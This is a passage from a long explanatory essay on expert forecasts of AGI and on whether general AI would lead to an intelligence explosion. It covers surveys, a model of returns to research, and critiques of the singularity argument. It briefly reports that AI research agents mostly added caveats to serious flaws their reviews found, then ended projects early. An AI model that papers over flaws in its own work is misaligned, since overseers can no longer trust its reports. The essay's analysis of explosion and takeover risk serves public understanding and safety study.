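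Etzioni had good evidence that few senior researchers thought superintelligence was close, but he had none for his headline. The research group AI Impacts later asked about the danger directly in a survey. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

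That survey is the latest of four in which AI Impacts has asked researchers published in leading AI conferences and journals almost the same questions. The researchers estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers and, in a separate question, when every occupation will be fully automatable. The table gives the year by which their combined answers reach a 50% chance of each.

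| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Over eight years, these researchers' forecast date for AI that can do all tasks moved 19 years earlier, and the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. If they had only been repeating the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away, the date would have moved one year later every year.

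Forecasts moved most between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both appeared in that time, but AI Impacts also changed its sample, drawing on six conferences and journals instead of two (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). AI Impacts published its latest results in September 2026, when they were already more than 18 months old, and they predate most of the progress described in the previous section.

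### All tasks or all occupations

The two right-hand columns of the table are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the December 2024 survey it is 56 years later.

According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts puts the two questions to different people, so the gap doesn't mean that any one person gave contradictory answers. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and the framing contribute, according to Portfolio. Perhaps people who read "task" think of something like an exam question, while people who read "occupation" think of a nurse or a judge.

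Forecasts also depend on how the question is framed. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the chance of a milestone will reach 50%, and asks others for the chance that it will have happened by a particular year. The two questions should produce the same forecast, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. That is at least twice the latest shift in the date for all tasks, from 2047 to 2042. The shift is still meaningful because AI Impacts kept its questions nearly constant, but the framing effect is too large to treat 2042 as accurate to within a few years.

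Wording also affects surveys that don't ask for a date. An AAAI panel reported in March 2025 that 76% of 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A respondent could think this and still expect somebody to find a better approach soon, so the result doesn't show that AGI is far off, although people often quote it as evidence of that. Respondents could also have differed on whether "current AI approaches" included reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which were only a few months old at the time.

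A small poll from October 2026 suggests that some researchers expect a new approach soon. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published on AI, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) gives the results. Some 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. In total, 66% thought AGI existed or would exist within five years, yet 52.4% said it required a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% of the sample must therefore have held both views, and most of those people presumably expect the breakthrough within five years. Cybernews defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than anyone.

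### The Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus and *AI 2027*

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. For its survey of April and May 2026, it defined AGI as a commercially available system that:

- outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks they do; and
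- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The experts' 50% chance by 2050 is conditional. Multiplying it by the 80% chance that the condition holds gives an unconditional chance of 40%. The same calculation turns their conditional 75% chance by 2065 into 60%, so the unconditional chance would reach 50% around 2057. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

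The panellists are also predicting their own future opinions, which can be confusing. In an earlier report, FRI asked what share of panellists would pick each of several descriptions of AI progress, then presented the answers as the chances of those outcomes. If everyone is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid progress", the chance that the panel as a whole will settle on rapid progress is close to zero, not 30%. The comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that FRI corrected the report after a reader pointed out the problem.

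Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, gives much earlier dates. Its main AGI question requires a single system to pass a long Turing test, answer exam questions, write code and assemble a model car. According to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), the median date was about 50 years away in 2020 and had moved to 2033 by early 2026. It had already fallen to 2031 by the end of 2024, then rose to 2033 during a year in which AI improved quickly. By late July 2026 it was October 2032.

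The earliest well-known dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how superhuman AI could arrive within a few years. Many readers took the title as a firm prediction, so Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year if a forecast has a long tail. For example, if someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and 2028 a 15% chance, and spreads the remaining 65% thinly over the following decades, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is well after 2028.

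The group has since moved its dates in both directions. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, reports that the group's December 2025 model gave May 2031 for an "automated coder" and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than the previous model. An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is much less demanding than FRI's AGI, and a company could reach it while AI was still poor at legal work. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's own date for the automated coder was 2028, and the group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved its dates slightly earlier again.

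The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* makes nine predictions for the following year. The last is just "AGI 2027" and, unlike the forecasts above, doesn't define what it predicts. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that without a definition, nobody will know how to grade it. Benaich grades his own predictions each year. Of the previous ten, he judged two right, five partly right and three wrong.

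### Selection and incentives

A company that persuades investors AGI is near can raise more money and may attract better staff. Its executives therefore have a reason to give early dates, and being wrong seldom does them much harm. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026, according to TechBullion. But company staff see unreleased models and internal results months before anyone else, so an early date from an insider may reflect salesmanship, better information or both.

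Academics have incentives too. Those who remember the AI winters know that overpromising damaged the field. Some have spent their careers on approaches that would matter much less if the companies' methods led to AGI. Few of them can experiment on the largest models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at frontier companies, but interviews can't show which group's judgement was distorted.

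Selection affects the AI Impacts figures in a more predictable way. Frontier companies now publish less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample, so their staff are probably underrepresented. Including more of them would probably have made the median forecast earlier, though not necessarily more accurate. About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in December 2024 replied. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, but they couldn't compare the opinions of those who replied with those who didn't.

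Insiders and outsiders can give very different forecasts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. It also cites experts and superforecasters who in 2025 gave an 8–20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Part of the gap may be legitimate, because the forecasts are about different events and Clark had nine more months of evidence. Incentives can't explain all disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

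### How recent short-range forecasts turned out

Many forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can already be checked, unlike those for 2042. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave it an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

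FRI's 2026 panel probably underestimated progress too. Its experts forecast that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters forecast 3.5. Before the survey closed, and with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, slightly below both forecasts.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also finds that forecasters underestimated progress in several areas. Todd, who sits on FRI's panel, was more optimistic than most and predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark at the end of 2026. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Todd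 estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts.

But Todd's comparison is biased toward finding that forecasts were too slow. He wrote in October, when AI could already have exceeded a forecast for the end of 2026, but it was much harder to show that a forecast was too fast because it still had time to come true. His own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may still prove too high. Most of the missed forecasts were also about benchmarks and sales, while forecasters who expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now were right.

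Famous predictions about AI's effects on the world have mostly erred the other way, toward too much change too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's anonymous website, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), had settled five prominent claims by September. Only the prediction of an olympiad gold was correct. The wrong ones included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the loudest claims, so its results are weak evidence about forecasters in general. Still, the contrast with Todd's results fits the previous section's finding that AI has been improving faster on tests than at whole jobs.

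The largest error was about mathematics. In 2023 the AI Impacts respondents expected AI to need another 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Todd reports that the December 2024 group gave an even later date, about 2054. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026. Alpöge chose the approach, so a strict judge might not count the proof as AI's own work, but hardly any of the respondents can have expected even a joint proof in 2026.

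The same people, in the same survey, forecast 2042 for all tasks. Their miss on mathematics is a good reason to doubt the precision of that date, but a weaker reason to move it much earlier, because AI has improved fastest in mathematics and "all tasks" includes those where it has improved slowest.

### What a median date can tell you

A median of 2042 means the forecasters think the event is as likely to happen before 2042 as after it, but they may still see a fair chance of it happening much sooner. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but respondents also gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027. FRI's experts, who had a late median and a strict definition of AGI, in effect gave it a 20% chance by 2039.

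Someone who wants to know whether the concern is near therefore needs the early end of the range at least as much as the middle. Parents buy life insurance because they might die while their children still depend on them, even if they will probably live much longer. For AI, the equivalent is the chance that it arrives before people have finished the preparation they think it needs.

The medians refute the claim that experts regard strong AI as a fantasy or centuries away. Only 3.9% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll said AGI was impossible, and even on the panel with the strictest definition, the median forecast falls within the lifetime of most people now at school. But the medians don't show that researchers agree. AI Impacts stresses that individuals disagreed a lot in its 2023 survey, and the combined date would look much the same if half had said 2030 and half 2060.

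It is also unsafe to assume that the medians will keep moving earlier. Their shift towards earlier dates suggests that the older forecasts were too late, but forecasters who knew they would give an earlier date next year should give it now. The medians on Metaculus and at the AI Futures Project have also moved in both directions.

The dates also apply only to the events described in the questions. FRI defines AGI as a system that beats excellent professionals in every desk job at a reasonable price, and none of these medians covers the dangerous but less general systems that Hendrycks and colleagues list.

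## Whether general AI would lead to superintelligence

A machine that matched people at every intellectual task would match them at AI research too. A company could use it to develop its successor, then use the successor to develop the next model, and so on. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers in an AI Impacts survey gave a median estimate of a 20% chance that this would lead to explosive growth two years after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

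### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. He thought there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first part of Good's argument is hard to fault. If the best machine people can build is a better designer than they are, it should be able to build a machine better than itself, provided one is possible. But Good doesn't establish how much better each new machine would be. Suppose the first successor is 10% better than the original, the next is 5% better than that, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on its maker, but none is more than about 21% better than the original.

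In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument from three premises. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the cleverest person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
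3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to design others, such as a natural disaster or a lack of motivation. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades or years. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) observed that on this timetable AI++ may be likely, but not within the lifetime of anyone alive today.

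Chalmers defends the second premise by arguing that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend. Having children is a reliable way to produce human-level intelligence, but parents can't extend it to produce something far cleverer. Companies can extend their present methods by using more computing power, better algorithms and more training, and have done so for years. It would be odd if this stopped working exactly at the human level, especially since models are already well past that level in some fields.

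The third premise needs much more support. Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the 25th generation is more than ten times as intelligent as the original. His evidence is that Alan Turing designed a computer, while being only somewhat better at design than an average person, who designs nothing of importance.

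In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that this example can't show that the relationship would hold through many rounds of improvement, because it comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that intelligence is not the same as skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer.

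Both criticisms are right, and they leave the third premise without much evidence. But superintelligence requires far less than AI++. Under Bostrom's definition, a machine has to greatly exceed the best human minds, which is a smaller gap than the one between people and mice. Superintelligence could therefore arrive even if the third premise is false.

### Whether good ideas run out

Thorstad is willing to assume that AI will approach human intelligence. He objects to the claim that a long period of accelerating growth will then carry machines several orders of magnitude beyond people. He calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth usually levels off. For example, a well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to centuries of accelerating growth, predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026, but it is a little over eight billion.

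Thorstad's main reason for expecting AI to level off is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Researchers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their productivity fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find, whoever is looking.

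The chip example can also be used against his argument. If productivity fell 18-fold while progress stayed steady, research effort had to grow about 18-fold, or just over four doublings. In the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort accompanied about five doublings of the transistor count. If the chips had done the research themselves, and effort had grown in line with the number of transistors, effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty.

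The standard reply to the objection about diminishing returns is that they slow progress only if problems get harder faster than the research workforce grows, and AI that does research adds to that workforce. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

His better answer is that more transistors don't mean proportionally more intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

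Whether progress looks linear depends on the units, though. In chess, every extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Weather forecasting supports Thorstad's argument better. Either way, AI progress can speed up research without making each machine proportionally more intelligent, because more efficient software also lets a company run more copies on the same chips.

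### A simple growth model

A small model shows when the growing workforce wins. Let S be the level of software, measured by how much AI research work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let E be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. Suppose that

S = E^r

and that, once AI does all the research, it supplies new effort at a rate proportional to S. The exponent r is the "returns to research". If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles S. If r is 0.5, S doubles only when the total effort quadruples.

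For S to double, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the doubling before it. Meanwhile, the workforce has become twice as large. Dividing the first number by the second gives the time each doubling takes compared with the previous one:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

The table gives the results if the first doubling takes a year.

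| r | Second doubling (years) | Third doubling (years) | First ten doublings (years) | All doublings (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1,023 | no limit |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 14.5 | no limit |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

When r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. No physical system can double infinitely many times, so the model must stop applying before then. Thorstad is right that such growth has to end, but it could still end only after a very large improvement, since ten doublings are already a thousandfold improvement.

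Moving r from just below 1 to just above it makes little difference at first, although most discussion concerns which side of 1 it falls on. Ten doublings take about six years if r is 1.2 and between 14 and 15 years if it is 0.9. When r is 0.9, each doubling takes longer than the last, so the growth isn't an explosion in the mathematical sense, but governments would still find it very hard to keep up with a thousandfold improvement in 15 years.

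Tom Davidson and a co-author similarly separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one in *rebooting the singularity*, their reply to Thorstad and other critics. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* also calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but argues that AI could still improve enough in a short time to matter for safety. Defending only these weaker claims is a fair reply about danger, but it gives up much of what Thorstad was attacking.

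### Estimates of r

The most recent major assessment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). They use a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, within about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as it is now.

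*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, takes a figure of about 1.25 from a study by Ege Erdil and colleagues of software in areas such as computer vision and chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the same study as inconclusive. In the online discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, a reader and one of the authors agreed that a 90% confidence interval from the study runs from 0.82 to 2.42. Progress would fizzle out at the low end of that range and accelerate explosively at the high end.

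In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight economists and AI researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take efficiency and effort to have each tripled every year, which makes r equal to 1. But they also list other estimates of efficiency growth, from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, which would give values of r from about 0.8 to 2.1 if effort tripled each year.

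The evidence therefore favours an r of at least 1, but too weakly to rely on. All these figures also describe research by people, mostly while companies were buying many more chips every year. If better algorithms depended on those chips, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution, and r would be lower when only the software improved.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, twice as many copies of an AI researcher do twice as much research. In the discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, a critic doubted this because identical copies would share the same blind spots. A company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer, Ava, would be a "literal groupthink factory". A co-author replied that Ava's copies could retrain and come up with new ideas, as people do, and that a company hiring more and more engineers has to settle for less talented ones. Both effects are real. If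 effort grows more slowly than S, say in proportion to S^γ with γ below 1, progress accelerates only when r × γ is above 1. With r at 1.25, a γ of 0.7 would prevent an explosion.

Experiments also need computing power. A million AI researchers would have many ideas but would have to test them on the same chips they run on. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. It isn't clear that experiments do need this, since researchers can already predict some results from much smaller ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an algorithm is useful only to a company with enough compute to exploit it. Better algorithms would then help until they made full use of the company's chips, and progress would stop until the company bought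 more.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the time that some steps take as a delay between an improvement in AI and the better research it produces. Large training runs can take three months or more. If every doubling needed a new three-month run, then with r at 2 this wait would begin to limit the pace at the sixth doubling. Software would still improve 16-fold a year after that, so the delay would rule out an explosion within days but would still allow very fast progress. Companies may also be able to avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

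Other limits come from the software itself. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, its efficiency on that chip can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of its own development that are easy to measure, and the remaining parts then hold up progress.

They also consider the possibility that AI could get rapidly better at the skills AI research requires, such as coding and optimization, without getting much better at anything else. This kind of intelligence explosion might produce a machine far better than people at programming and mathematics but still mediocre at negotiation or medicine, which would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. However, such a machine might discover how to make AI learn from very little data, which would help it in every field.

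The model is too pessimistic because it holds the number of chips fixed, whereas better AI earns money that companies can spend on more chips. This loop is slower than the software loop because factories and power stations take years to build, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are already using it.

Good's argument establishes that there could be a feedback loop, but the loop's speed has to be measured. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it, a feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself".

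### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% earlier in the year. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that the AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic produced the figure itself, using its own models to rate the work.

Even if the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else went on as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude also helps with much of the rest, so the real gain may be larger. But the calculation makes it less surprising that Anthropic, in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. Davidson later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but a single doubling is not an explosion unless the faster progress leads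 to a further increase in speed.

Other company figures have similar limits. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but that figure doesn't measure what the agents accomplished. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

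Cunningham and colleagues use some of these figures to test the growth model's assumption that doubling S doubles research effort. On past trends, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch's capabilities index (ECI) by about 4.5 points, so the assumption holds only if each point adds about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from when Anthropic's coding agent was new and its benefit was unclear. If engineers became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9%, and doubling software efficiency would increase research effort by only about half.

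They conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for progress to accelerate on its own, though the loops seem to be strengthening. They acknowledge that the calculation is very rough. The 15% threshold assumes that r is 1. If r were 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would exceed it. But if engineers were only twice as productive, each point would add about 4%, which is below both thresholds. Research also needs more than staff time, so making engineers faster increases total research effort by less than it increases their own output.

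Outside researchers have tested whether AI can run a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own model use, and additional credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

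The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas, much like those of the human researchers, and then tested them on tiny or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When automated reviews pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats. Both projects finished early with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, even though neither paper had ever passed the agents' own reviews. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

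The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two projects is a very small sample. Both companies have released stronger models since then. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with full automation being very close, because knowing when to abandon an approach is much of what a senior researcher does. The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 64%, because choosing a good next step in somebody else's project is easier than noticing that your own has failed.

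In September 2026, Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat and asked where the intelligence explosion was. That reading no longer fits the company's November figures, which showed success rates at least double those in March. His doubts about whether AI can do dependable work have held up better.

Chan and colleagues accept that AI hasn't yet made research productive enough to start an intelligence explosion, but think that newer systems are probably approaching that point. They write that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to some tentative extrapolations. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Agreement between academics and company insiders is some evidence for their view, although the insiders work for companies whose value depends partly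 on this prospect.

They want governments to require companies to report their spending on staff, on experiments and on running AI that does research. Cunningham and colleagues need the same numbers to improve their estimate, and found no public data on spending to run such AI.

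## The claim that superintelligence is only theoretical

People who call superintelligence "only theoretical" may mean that nobody has built one, that nobody ever could, or that the idea is too vague to refer to anything. Primers on AI rarely say which, so a reader can easily come away believing that experts have shown superintelligence to be impossible, when the writer meant only that none exists yet.

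### Nobody has built one

IBM uses "strictly theoretical" in this mildest sense, since the same explainer lists narrow AI as the only type that exists today. Musk aside, hardly anyone disputes that superintelligence doesn't exist yet. But IBM's claim is also true partly by definition, because its "super AI" would have emotions, needs and desires of its own. A machine that outdid everyone at every intellectual task but had no desires wouldn't count. Good's and Bostrom's definitions concern only performance.

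The fact that a technology doesn't exist yet is weak evidence about how soon it will arrive. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and soon afterwards thought of the chain reaction, in which each neutron that hits a nucleus releases more than one new neutron, though he didn't know of an element that would do this. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago four years later. Rutherford was right that the method he knew used far more energy than it released, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find another.

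By contrast, nobody sells electricity from fusion yet, although physicists worked out in the 1930s how fusion powers the Sun. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would control fusion within two decades. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction (3.15 megajoules) than its lasers had put in (2.05), but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

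Nuclear fission and fusion power could both have been called theoretical in 1935, so people had to look at the obstacles to judge which would be running within ten years. Fission needed one discovery and then developed quickly, while fusion has needed decades of engineering. It isn't clear which of these superintelligence resembles more.

Brent Smolinski, an IBM executive, names some obstacles in IBM's *AI superintelligence*, an article prompted by Sam Altman's remark that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Smolinski doubts that we are "in the right zip code". He says a language model needs the whole internet to learn to hold a conversation, while a person needs a tiny fraction of it, and he thinks a superintelligence would also need creativity, real-time learning and consciousness. The lack of real-time learning is a serious obstacle, as the section on trends explained.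 The others are weaker, because a machine that needed far more data than a person could still surpass everyone once it had learned, and Smolinski is only guessing that the most original kind of creativity depends on consciousness.

### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025), a management researcher at the University of Tunis, puts more weight on the fact that no intelligence explosion has happened yet. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, he calls the explosion an elegant possibility that nobody has observed in the sixty years since Good described it. He calls the whole chain of reasoning, from explosion to superintelligence to catastrophe, a "speculative hypothesis". He also considers it a distraction, which the next section discusses.

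In 1965, Good claimed that an intelligence explosion would follow once a machine could design machines better than people can. One critic argues that sixty years without an explosion should make us more sceptical of this claim. But no such machine existed between 1965 and 2025, so believers and sceptics alike would have expected no explosion in that time. The long wait is evidence that building such a machine is hard, but it is almost no evidence about what would happen afterwards.

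El Louadi also offers two charts. One shows the error of AI models falling smoothly from 2012 to 2025, without the sudden bend that an intelligence explosion would produce. He calculated the expected error from the growth in training compute, using a published formula, rather than plotting measured errors, so the line would have been smooth however the models performed. The other chart shows annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose about fivefold. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, and the best models were already near 90%, so the gains had to shrink. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which was much harder for models at first, the best models went from failing nearly every problem to solving nearly all of them in little over a year.

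His best evidence was that people had devised every major new design between 2023 and 2025, and that no system had kept improving itself without them. This has only partly held up, because Claude now leads some of Anthropic's research, as the previous section described. But people still set the direction, and the feedback doesn't yet seem strong enough to make progress accelerate on its own. So "speculative" is still a fair word for the explosion, though a speculative hypothesis can still have a one in five chance of being true.

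### Whether mathematics rules it out

If superintelligence were impossible in principle, the rest of the debate would be pointless. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the case they first made in a 2022 book, which is that even AGI is mathematically impossible. In outline:

1. Computers can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
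2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely a whole person living in natural and social surroundings.
3. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

The third premise relies on the idea of a non-ergodic process, in which what happens to one case over time differs from the average over many cases. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a gambler's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The money grows by an average of 5% a round, so gamblers who start with £100 have an average of about £13,000 after 100 rounds, because a few of them win enormous sums. But a typical gambler, who wins 50 rounds and loses 50, ends with about 52p.

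Landgrebe and Smith think human life is non-ergodic in a much messier way, because past events keep changing what can happen next. Machine learning relies on the assumption that a system will meet the same mixture of cases in use as in training. If the mixture keeps changing, low error in training does not guarantee good performance later.

One common objection is that a brain is a physical system, and a powerful enough computer could in principle simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this principle is a conjecture, and that the simulation would have to start from the exact state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could measure. Another objection is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. They reply that the theorem behind this objection proves only that a suitable network exists, not that training would find it. They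 add that the theorem applies to a fixed function, whereas human behaviour keeps changing. Both answers are reasonable, and they refute the claim that some theorem shows AGI must be possible.

They don't establish that AGI is impossible, though, because a machine could succeed without a guarantee of success. People mostly manage, even though nothing guarantees that their experience will prepare them for tomorrow. Landgrebe and Smith admit this when they write that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence. If the brain copes without a complete mathematical model of the world, a machine might too. An autopilot, for example, can't predict the next gust of wind, but it can measure how far the plane has tilted and correct the tilt.

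Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the autopilot's task is simple, and that matching human intelligence as a whole would require copying the system that produces it. They most need to defend the second claim, because engineers often match an ability without copying the system behind it. Deep Blue's designers, for example, built a machine that beat Kasparov at chess without modeling his brain.

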